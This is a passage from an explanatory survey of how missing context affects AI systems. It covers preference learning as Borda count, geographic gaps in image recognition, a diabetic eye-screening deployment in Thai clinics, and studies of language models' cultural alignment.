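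Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the scores mean when the disagreement is real. They let the value of an answer depend on a hidden context, which could be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a passing lapse of judgement. Their theorem states that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that it wins against an answer drawn at random from the pool:

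BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ p(a,b)

The sum runs over all n answers b, and p(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, with ties counting as half. The theorem is then

û(a) > û(b) if and only if BC(a) > BC(b)

It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a reward model free to give each answer any score.

The proof is short, especially in the version by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When training has found the best scores, a small change to û(a) can no longer reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to û(a) is zero. Working out that slope gives

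(1/n) · Σ σ(û(a) − û(b)) = (1/n) · Σ p(a,b) = BC(a)

The average win rate that the model predicts for an answer a equals a's actual average win rate. The predicted rate is the same function of the score for every answer, and it always increases with the score. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the connection to hidden context and its implications for RLHF.

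### When most raters gain a little and a few lose a lot

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

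Now put invented numbers on it. Compared with an answer that mentions the grant, an answer that omits it is worth 1 more to 80% of raters and 10 less to the other 20%. The omission wins 80% of the comparisons, so its score is higher by

ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

But its average value is 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 10 = −1.2. The score would be the same if the poorer students lost 1,000 instead of 10, because each rater reports only which answer is better, not how much better.

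This version assumes that raters always choose the answer that is better for them. Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal a little more about the size of the difference between answers, because they make more mistakes when it is small. If each rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the omission would still win about 58% of comparisons, but its lead would shrink to 0.34.

With only two answers, the Borda count amounts to majority rule. With three or more, it can go against both the majority and the average, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues:

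| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The 10% who get only 1 from B are among the 40% who get nothing from A. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, yet B gets the highest score because 90% prefer it to C. If C were removed, A would score highest. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which can produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings, each of which counts as a separate answer.

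*AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about distributing humanitarian aid, applies the theorem to culture. A single score fitted to judgements from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds. *AllotNet* also says that Borda count can rank a dominated option highest. That is wrong if "dominated" means that every rater prefers the same other option, because the preferred option then does at least as well against every opponent and gets a higher count. Halpern and colleagues describe unanimous preferences being overruled, but only when the reward model cannot score each answer freely, such as when it must compute scores from a fixed set of features.

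Borda count also has defenders, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that divide them, although critics say this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it gives little weight to extreme preferences, which could be dangerous to cater to. They also prove that it ranks answers by average value when the hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The two rankings can differ when the context affects some answers much more than others, as income does with the Pell Grant.

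In general, even a better algorithm cannot recover the average value from the same data. For example, suppose half the raters in one population gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, for an average of +1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly when asked whether they want the answer, so the data are identical and no algorithm can tell which population produced them.

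Even with the correct average, everyone would get the same answer. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant to all students is worth 0 on average, and omitting it for all is worth −1.2. Omitting it only for the well-off students is worth 0.8, which no voting rule can reach without information about who is asking.

### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to find out where the raters' hidden context matters. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

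Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads the probability over ten fixed score levels. In both, training adjusts the ranges to fit the raters' choices.

Wins and losses against many opponents can reveal how widely raters' opinions of an answer vary, at least if the assumed shape of that range is roughly right. An answer that half the raters love and half hate will win about half its comparisons against good and bad opponents alike. A middling answer beats most of the bad ones and loses to most of the good ones.

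For a whole dataset, the method gives r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves. It attributes the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context.

The main experiment used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets isn't given the instruction each rater followed. This barely mattered at first, because most of the harmlessness questions were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the models inferred the instruction from the type of question. To remove this clue, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They had to remove a clue to hide the context, which is good evidence that capable models can infer a lot of it.

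Without the clue, r² fell as expected. The bell-curve version gave 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-level version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These values differ so much for the same data that a single r² means little, but both versions ranked the three datasets in the same order.

The researchers then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of the pairs. The new models did slightly worse when they ranked answers by average score, at 31% and 32%. They did better with a cautious rule that scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so that an answer some raters would strongly reject gets a low score. This rule reduced the rate to 20% for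 the bell-curve version and 13% for the ten-level version, but accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions fell by about two points from the standard model's 68%.

These results are for reward models, and the researchers did not use those models to train a chatbot. The hidden context was an instruction with two settings, which is simpler than culture or income. The cautious rule would probably help in the Pell Grant case because it would mark down an answer that badly hurts a minority, but it would equally mark down an answer that most people need and a few hate.

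### Separate scores for separate people

Later work mostly tries to recover the context. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward model with several, one for each presumed group of raters, and weights them according to the prompt. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a small set of basic scoring functions from many people and describes each new person by how much weight they give to each function. There are few weights, so a few comparisons are enough to estimate them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's preferences from a handful of example choices, much as a chatbot picks up a task from examples in the prompt. *AllotNet* instead uses recorded facts to choose one of several sets of moral weights.

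How well such methods work depends on what the data record. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The two accounts differ on the minimum, but both require several judgements known to come from the same person. A dataset that pools anonymous single choices does not record which ones came from the same person, though a random code for each rater would do so without revealing names. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time has made no earlier choices for the system to learn from, so it has to start from average preferences unless it asks or already has other information about them.

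## How do image and medical systems perform outside the places their data came from?

Photographs gave researchers an early way to measure how much missing context reduces a system's accuracy. If they know where a picture was taken, they can compare accuracy across countries. They started with the public image collections that many developers were using for training.

### Bridegrooms in Hyderabad

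Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, examined where the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images came from. The collections then had about 14 million and 9 million pictures. Neither recorded countries, so the researchers inferred them from web addresses and surrounding text, which worked for about 2 million pictures in Open Images and a smaller share of ImageNet. Of the pictures they could place, 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. In each collection, about 1% of the placed pictures came from China and about 2% from India, though the two countries have over a third of the world's people.

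The researchers then asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of bridegrooms and other people from their own communities. Models trained on either collection gave the correct label "bridegroom" a much lower probability for the groom pictures than for the standard test images. The ImageNet model often labelled the Indian grooms "chain mail". The researchers also checked which part of each picture most influenced the output, and in every case they looked at, it was the face rather than the clothes.

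Some other kinds of picture got similar results in every country. The study reports probabilities, not error rates, so it doesn't show how often a user would get a wrong answer. It may also understate the problem, because the workers found the pictures through web search, which relies partly on image recognition and so tends to find pictures that software already recognises.

### Soap that looks like food

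Two years later, DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook measured the accuracy of six systems on household objects in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. The pictures came from Dollar Street, a project that sent photographers into homes around the world and recorded each family's country and income. The test used 20,455 pictures of 117 kinds of object, from a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system made five guesses per picture, and human judges decided whether any matched the label.

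Six image-recognition systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photos from households living on less than $50 a month than on photos from those living on more than $3,500, with both amounts adjusted for local prices. They were 15 to 20 points less accurate on photos from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on photos from the United States. All six labelled a photo of soap in a Nepalese home as food, and Microsoft's also suggested cheese, bread and cake.

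The income figures are more reliable than the country figures. Each income bracket had about 2,400 pictures, but the 264 homes were spread across 54 countries, or about five per country, so one country's result may depend on a few families.

DeVries and colleagues blamed the narrow geography of the training data and the practice of collecting pictures with English search terms. Their searches for "wedding" on the photo site Flickr returned very different pictures in English and Hindi.

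### How much have newer models improved?

Accuracy has risen since then, but most evidence suggests the gap between rich and poor homes has not closed. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that progress on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much improvement on standard tests as on geographically diverse ones. With the best models of the time, the differences between regions had nearly tripled.

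Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025), a model that matches images with text in many languages, scored 55.2% on Dollar Street, compared with 52.1% for its predecessor of the same size. These figures are not comparable with those from the 2019 study, which used different scoring. Its developers conclude that quality has become more balanced across cultures, but they found little or no benefit when they split the object-recognition results by income and region. *STAMP* (2026), which tests a way of predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, also found that better models gained more accuracy on pictures from richer homes than on those from poorer ones.

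More data may help if developers keep the unusual examples. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found that at 100 billion examples, scores on many common Western-centred tests had nearly stopped rising, while scores on tests of cultural diversity were still improving substantially. Quality filters, which usually raise scores on the common tests, could make the data less diverse. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) searched for place names in captions of everyday things such as houses and roads, and found that three collections developers use still have large regional disparities.

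Recent chatbots that can answer questions about pictures still make many mistakes about where things come from. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right country for 66.7% of cultural images. After the researchers used AI to alter the images, its accuracy fell to between 35% and 50%, depending on the alteration. Newer OpenAI models may do better.

Image and video systems do not always perform best on Western content. *Polytropos* (2026) tested whether AI could identify the culture a museum object came from. The success rate was 80% for East Asia, 55% for Europe and 25% for the Americas. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found that text-to-video models depicted tourist attractions about equally well across regions. The researchers suggest that these models may not yet have expert knowledge of any region, in which case a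 gap could open as they improve.

### Poverty, bad photographs or wrong labels?

A gap in accuracy between Burkina Faso and the United States could come from poverty alone. DeVries and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis on 2,221 pictures from India, and accuracy again rose with income. Since these pictures all came from one country, income or something associated with it must affect accuracy independently of country. Measuring how much the country adds would require comparing homes with equal incomes in different countries, but Dollar Street has too few homes per country to do this well.

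Even if poverty explains most of the gap, the training data could still be partly responsible. A model might fail on pictures from poor homes because it was trained on few of them, or because the pictures are hard for anyone to recognise. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which features of the pictures cause errors. They studied several models, including CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model whose accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and noted the differences.

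Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. Unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were most associated with the gap in accuracy. Annotators marked texture as distinctive in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of pictures from high-income homes. A model trained to depend less on texture did 4.1 points better on the low-income pictures marked this way, so at least some of the difficulty comes from what models have learned.

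The study is less convincing on two other points. The "typical" pictures were the ones an existing model had recognised with the most confidence, so models would be expected to do worse on pictures that looked different. The researchers also reported that uneven training data explained little, because the number of training pictures of an object hardly predicted accuracy. But that number doesn't take into account where the pictures came from, such as how many of the soap pictures were from Nepal.

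Some of the apparent errors come from the test's labels. Dollar Street often labels things by their use, so a straw mat can count as a "bed" and a pot for keeping food cool as a "refrigerator". In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to relabel the collection and found that an average of 38% of pictures per topic showed something other than what the label named. Replacing the names with descriptions of function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", shrank CLIP's gap between high and low incomes by a median of 6 points. The pictures stayed the same, so the labels must account for part of the original gap.

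Gustafson and colleagues asked whether people from the region where a picture was taken understood its labels better than outsiders did. Among pictures with disputed labels, local annotators rejected 49.1% of the labels and outsiders rejected 46.8%. The similar rates are evidence against a regional difference in how people understand the words, but they also mean that many of the disputed labels seemed wrong to both groups.

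In *Where on Earth?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search located 65.6% of samples from YouTube to within a kilometre, but 6.4% of those from the Chinese video site Bilibili. The YouTube samples came mainly from Europe and America, and the Bilibili ones mainly from China. The researchers attribute the gap to regional bias, but the Bilibili samples may have contained fewer clues. A fair comparison would need locations that local people find equally easy to identify.

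*No Filter* (2024) separated the effect of language from that of culture by training models on the same lightly filtered pictures from around the world, once with the original captions and once with English translations. Any difference in results therefore comes from the language of the captions.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but it had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. A Google system detected the retinal damage with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes.

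Google's researchers had already tested such a system on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 pictures from the national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. The accuracy figures therefore did not cover unclear pictures, which caused much of the trouble in the clinics.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even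 when the nurse saw no sign of disease. That could mean missing work and travelling a long way.

The images also had to go to a remote server, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

The dark and blurred pictures were a problem with the image data, because the model had learned from high-quality scans. The slow internet and the distance to a specialist were problems with the clinic's circumstances, and would have remained even with a better model. The rejections involved both kinds of problem, because poor images led to no result and the referral rule then meant that the patient had to travel.

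The researchers fixed the second part without changing the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Huyskes, Sapignoli and Primiero argue in *Travelling ML Models Across Different Socio-Technical Contexts and Purposes* that a model always needs some "translation" when it moves to a new setting. In Thailand, this included a change to the paperwork.

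Some nurses also hoped the system would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues.

The screening system remained accurate in the clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For disease that threatened sight, the system was right 94.7% of the time and the specialists 93.5%, a difference that could be chance. The system caught 91.4% of cases (its sensitivity), and the specialists caught 84.8%. The system correctly cleared 95.4% of healthy patients (its specificity), and the specialists cleared 95.5%. These figures do not measure the waiting and travelling that Beede and colleagues saw.

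Poor photographs are a problem in rich countries as well as in places like Thailand. MDedge reports an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics, where a trained photographer did. Since the country was the same, the set-up of the clinic is the more likely cause, though the two groups of patients may also have differed.

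Training on local pictures can solve much of the image problem. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system built from pictures that field workers took of 16,247 eyes at 20 sites in India, using handheld cameras and no drops to widen the pupil. These conditions are difficult, and *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in gradable images from this method. The Indian system still reached 93.9% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity, although the researchers trained and tested it on data from the same group of sites.

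### Right in general, wrong for the patient

When the same image calls for different diagnoses in different patients, the problem is concept shift, and more images don't help. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* describes a pattern of abnormal immune cells in tissue samples that may suggest ordinary lymphoma in most people but a different disorder in someone who has had a transplant. PathChat, a system that reads both images and text, gave more weight to the transplant disorder when the clinical note said "post-transplant patient". Systems given only the image can't make this adjustment. They also flag harmless immune reactions and tissue crushed during preparation, and causes like these accounted for up to 40% of alerts in one series.

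*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that a model trained at a single large cancer centre may fail in a community hospital, because the scanners, procedures, patients and disease rates are different. A difference in disease rates alone can make positive results much less reliable. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same as in the Thai study, 83% of positive results would be correct in a clinic where 20% of patients have sight-threatening disease, but only 29% would be correct where 2% have it.

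Medical AI can also reproduce the routines and priorities of the places that supplied its data. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* calls this tendency "clinical tropism". *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* found that Chinese language models did better than foreign ones on a Chinese radiation oncology exam and linked this to local knowledge. But the exam was multiple choice, and doing well on it doesn't show that a model can plan a patient's treatment.

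*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* points out that where specialists are few and overworked, AI may match them without being good enough. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues avoided relying on that comparison alone by judging both the system and the Thai specialists against a separate set of expert grades.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to advice that a patient can't follow. High-income countries have 76.2 ophthalmologists per million people and low-income countries have 3.7, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. Advice to see an ophthalmologist is sound in both, but where there are so few, a false positive may take an appointment from someone who is going blind.

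## Do language models answer in ways that fit the user's culture?

People disagree about questions such as whether a grown son should stay near his ageing parents, and the usual answer differs between countries. Nobody can check such answers the way a doctor can check whether a retina is damaged, so researchers compare a language model's answers with those of a country's population. They call the closeness of the match cultural alignment.

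### Putting a model on a map of values

Most of the human answers come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust since the 1980s. Researchers ask a model the same questions and often plot the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Each of the map's two axes is based on five questions.

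| Axis | Meaning of the two ends | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Religion, obedience and traditional family norms matter a great deal, or they matter less | Importance of God; national pride; respect for authority; whether abortion is justifiable; whether children should learn faith and obedience or independence and determination |
| Survival to self-expression | Economic and physical security come first, or tolerance, participation and quality of life do | Happiness; trust in other people; willingness to sign petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; which national goals matter most |

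*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the calculation. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, turns the ten answers into two scores, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. A model's answers go through the same steps. If the model lands at (x₁, y₁) and the country at (x₂, y₂), the distance between them is

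d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

and a smaller d means closer alignment.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), the first widely cited study of this kind, compared the cultural values expressed by OpenAI's models with those of 107 countries and territories. The revised version covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (released in May 2024). The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's cultural distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

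The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This prompt improved the match for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Its average distance across all countries fell much less, from 2.42 to 1.57, about as far as its default position was from Uruguay.

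For some countries, the match got much worse when the prompt mentioned the country. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. The model may have exaggerated what sets these countries apart, but the distances alone can't show that.

### Newer models and changing values

Models from 2026 seem much better at describing a country that the prompt names. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four of them on 40 countries: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They asked each model to estimate what share of the population would choose each option, rather than collecting single answers. Naming the country cut the average distance from that country's latest survey position by 61% to 71%, depending on the model, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The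 comparison is rough because the two studies used different countries and scoring.

The errors were largest for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five places with the largest errors. Most of these places have plenty of text online in their main language, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to fully explain the errors.

The same models were poor at tracking how values had changed. Daryani and colleagues had survey results from about 1999 to 2023 and asked the models about each country in each survey year. In ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, values had moved fairly steadily in one direction. The models reproduced only part of that movement, with medians from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen.

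India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had reversed direction. The researchers counted a model as reproducing a country's reversal if it turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. Across four models and six countries, this happened in four of 24 cases. Claude matched the timing of Zimbabwe's reversal but covered only 19% of the distance.

Most of the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values in these years, so a model could do well on general direction by moving every country the same way. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's estimated changes between periods, so that its estimate for 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model had information about timing, shuffling should make its match worse. Only Gemini's match got worse in every version of the test.

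When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. This gap probably overstates how out of date the answers are, because an answer could match an older survey but never a future one, so random errors always counted as lag.

An error of a few years matters little in a rough description of a country today, but it matters more when researchers use models in place of survey respondents to study generations or changing attitudes, because the models tend to understate change.

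### How much of the measurement is noise?

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model's survey answers reflect something lasting about the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They first checked whether the models' answers were stable by asking 180 survey questions and changing only the layout. For example, they listed "not at all important" first instead of last, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing a list could therefore change a model's answer by more than a typical country's answer differs from the international average.

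Results from indirect tests were also unstable. The models rated versions of the same job application letter that differed in cultural tone, such as one more individualist and one more collectivist. When the models had to give reasons before the rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues next tested extrapolation, which means judging a model's overall cultural fit from a few topics. They grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only a few. The new groups matched the full grouping barely better than chance. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so the problem is judging any culture by a small part of its values. This is a good reason to be cautious about cultural maps with only two axes.

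Finally, they tested steerability, or whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Software that optimised the prompt reduced this to 1.94. On that measure, the answers of people in Brazil would usually be a better guide to Jordanian opinion than those of a model asked to act Jordanian.

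That seems to contradict Daryani and colleagues, whose models gave answers close to those of the country they were describing. Newer models may explain some of the difference, and so may the methods. A model that picks one option per question will look extreme beside a national average, which mixes everyone's answers. Daryani and colleagues avoided this by asking for percentages. They also combined the answers into two axes, where an error on one question can cancel an error on another.

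The choice of answer options can even produce a finding. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and reported that it valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues ran similar comparisons for 11 countries. The model again preferred some countries when it had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time when that option was available. The neutral answer isn't necessarily truer, since training could teach a model to pick it whatever its other tendencies. But a study that used only one of the two formats would have missed this difference.

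In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the noise. They gave twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, in 30 versions that varied the wording and the tone (neutral, friendly or combative). They also repeated one version ten times to pick up random variation. For each pair of a model and a question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

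NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 versions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 pairs (42%).

A change in tone alone moved Mistral-7B, a small model, by 2.4 units on the map. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer. Another three pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion every time, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Such questions do much to separate countries on the map, so refusals remove some of its most useful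 information.

Even so, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map landed in its self-expression half, including four from China. The noise and the clustering are compatible because σ_culture measures the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave almost the same Western answer, the spread would be close to zero and the ratio would be large, however far all of them were from Jordan. A high ratio therefore means that the survey can't reliably distinguish the models from one another, though as a group they can still be clearly far from Jordan. The ratio also applies to single answers, and averaging over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, cancels some of the noise.

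The evidence supports the broad claim that models lean towards self-expression values when researchers ask in English and name no country, and that naming a country usually moves their answers towards that country's. GPT-4o's default distance of 4.10 from Jordan is well beyond the largest shift caused by tone. The evidence does not support finer claims, such as that GPT-4o's answers are closer to Finland's (0.20) than to the Netherlands' (0.45), or that one company's model fits a culture slightly better than another's.

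The cause of the lean is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues suggested that it could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the main reason, because the Chinese models lean the same way. But those models may also have learned from a lot of English text, and the study did not test them with Chinese prompts.

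### Family advice in fluent Indonesian

In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, the anthropologist Barkin (2026) describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in perfect Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin regards this as American advice, because Indonesian families tend to care more about consensus and harmony.

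Barkin then tried a few questions on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One concerned *malu*, a word often translated as "shame" that also covers an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition, but when the word merely appeared in a scenario, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. The models had learned the local meaning but did not use it in the scenario, much as GPT-4o called pumpkins orange in Japanese until the question mentioned Japan.

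A shortage of Indonesian feedback may partly explain why language models' answers don't always fit Indonesian culture. *IndoPref* (2025) describes its dataset as the first collection of human preferences to consist of material that Indonesian speakers wrote themselves. One earlier dataset used prompts translated from English.

Barkin's evidence is an anecdote and some small tests that he judged himself. Two larger experiments compared advice across languages, though neither included Indonesian. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten dilemmas about family, work and health to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He varied the language and the user's stated country separately, and two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

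When the country was stated in both languages, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4. These shifts were small and in opposite directions, so users can't rely on language alone to bring the advice closer to local values. Stating the country had a larger effect, making advice from all three models more collectivist. But the scoring models also saw the country's name, and they may have rated advice for an Indian, for example, as more collectivist because of it.

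The study's main result, that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values, is less reliable. The survey questions it uses for comparison seem to fit the dilemmas badly. Its scale also puts Nigeria at the lowest possible value on divorce, which could be right only if every Nigerian respondent had given the same extreme answer.

All three models strongly favoured personal choice in marriage, but they tended to recommend caution to an employee who wanted to contradict a manager. This is another example of the extrapolation problem, because a model's advice on marriage would be a poor guide to its advice on work.

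Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared two ways of getting culturally specific advice from language models. The model either answered in another language and the researchers translated the answer into English, or it answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language. They tested eight models and twelve languages besides English, using 600 real questions about interpersonal problems from an online forum.

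One question was about a boyfriend who responds to any criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it played a Korean speaker in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility and warning him that "we're not solving anything". Models in general chose confrontation over withdrawal or a less direct approach more often when they played a native speaker, and their advice was also less concrete.

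So the language of an answer can affect its content as well as its wording, and telling a model to role-play is no substitute for having it answer in that language. Won and Hu stress that their results do not show which version is closer to what Koreans would say, because they did not ask any Koreans. The case against the Indonesian advice has a similar weakness. Barkin knows the country well, but a proper test would have many Indonesians judge the answers without knowing where they came from.

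### Dinner times and school snacks

Everyday knowledge is easier to test because local people can supply the answers. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) asked at least five native speakers in each place about ordinary life, such as when people have dinner or what schoolchildren eat as a snack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the local language and, for most places, in English.

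| Place | Local language | Correct in local language (%) | Correct in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt | Egyptian Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco | Moroccan Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Using the local language helped in France and Japan but hurt where the model was probably weak in that language, as with Irish and Basque. There were exceptions, such as Ecuador, where GPT-4.1 did better in English than in Spanish, even though Spanish has a great deal of training text.

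GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% in Tamil for Singapore but 38.6% in Tamil for Sri Lanka, so weakness in the language can't fully explain the lower score. The gap suggests that the model had learned less about Sri Lankan life. Its best score was 85.2%, for Singapore in English.

The scoring accepted an answer only if it matched one that local people had given, ignoring differences in spelling and word endings, so some reasonable answers counted as wrong. This may affect some languages more than others. GPT-4.1 is also no longer a leading model, but the contest let other teams use any system they liked, and the top-ranked team's average was 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1's.

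### Should a model follow the majority?

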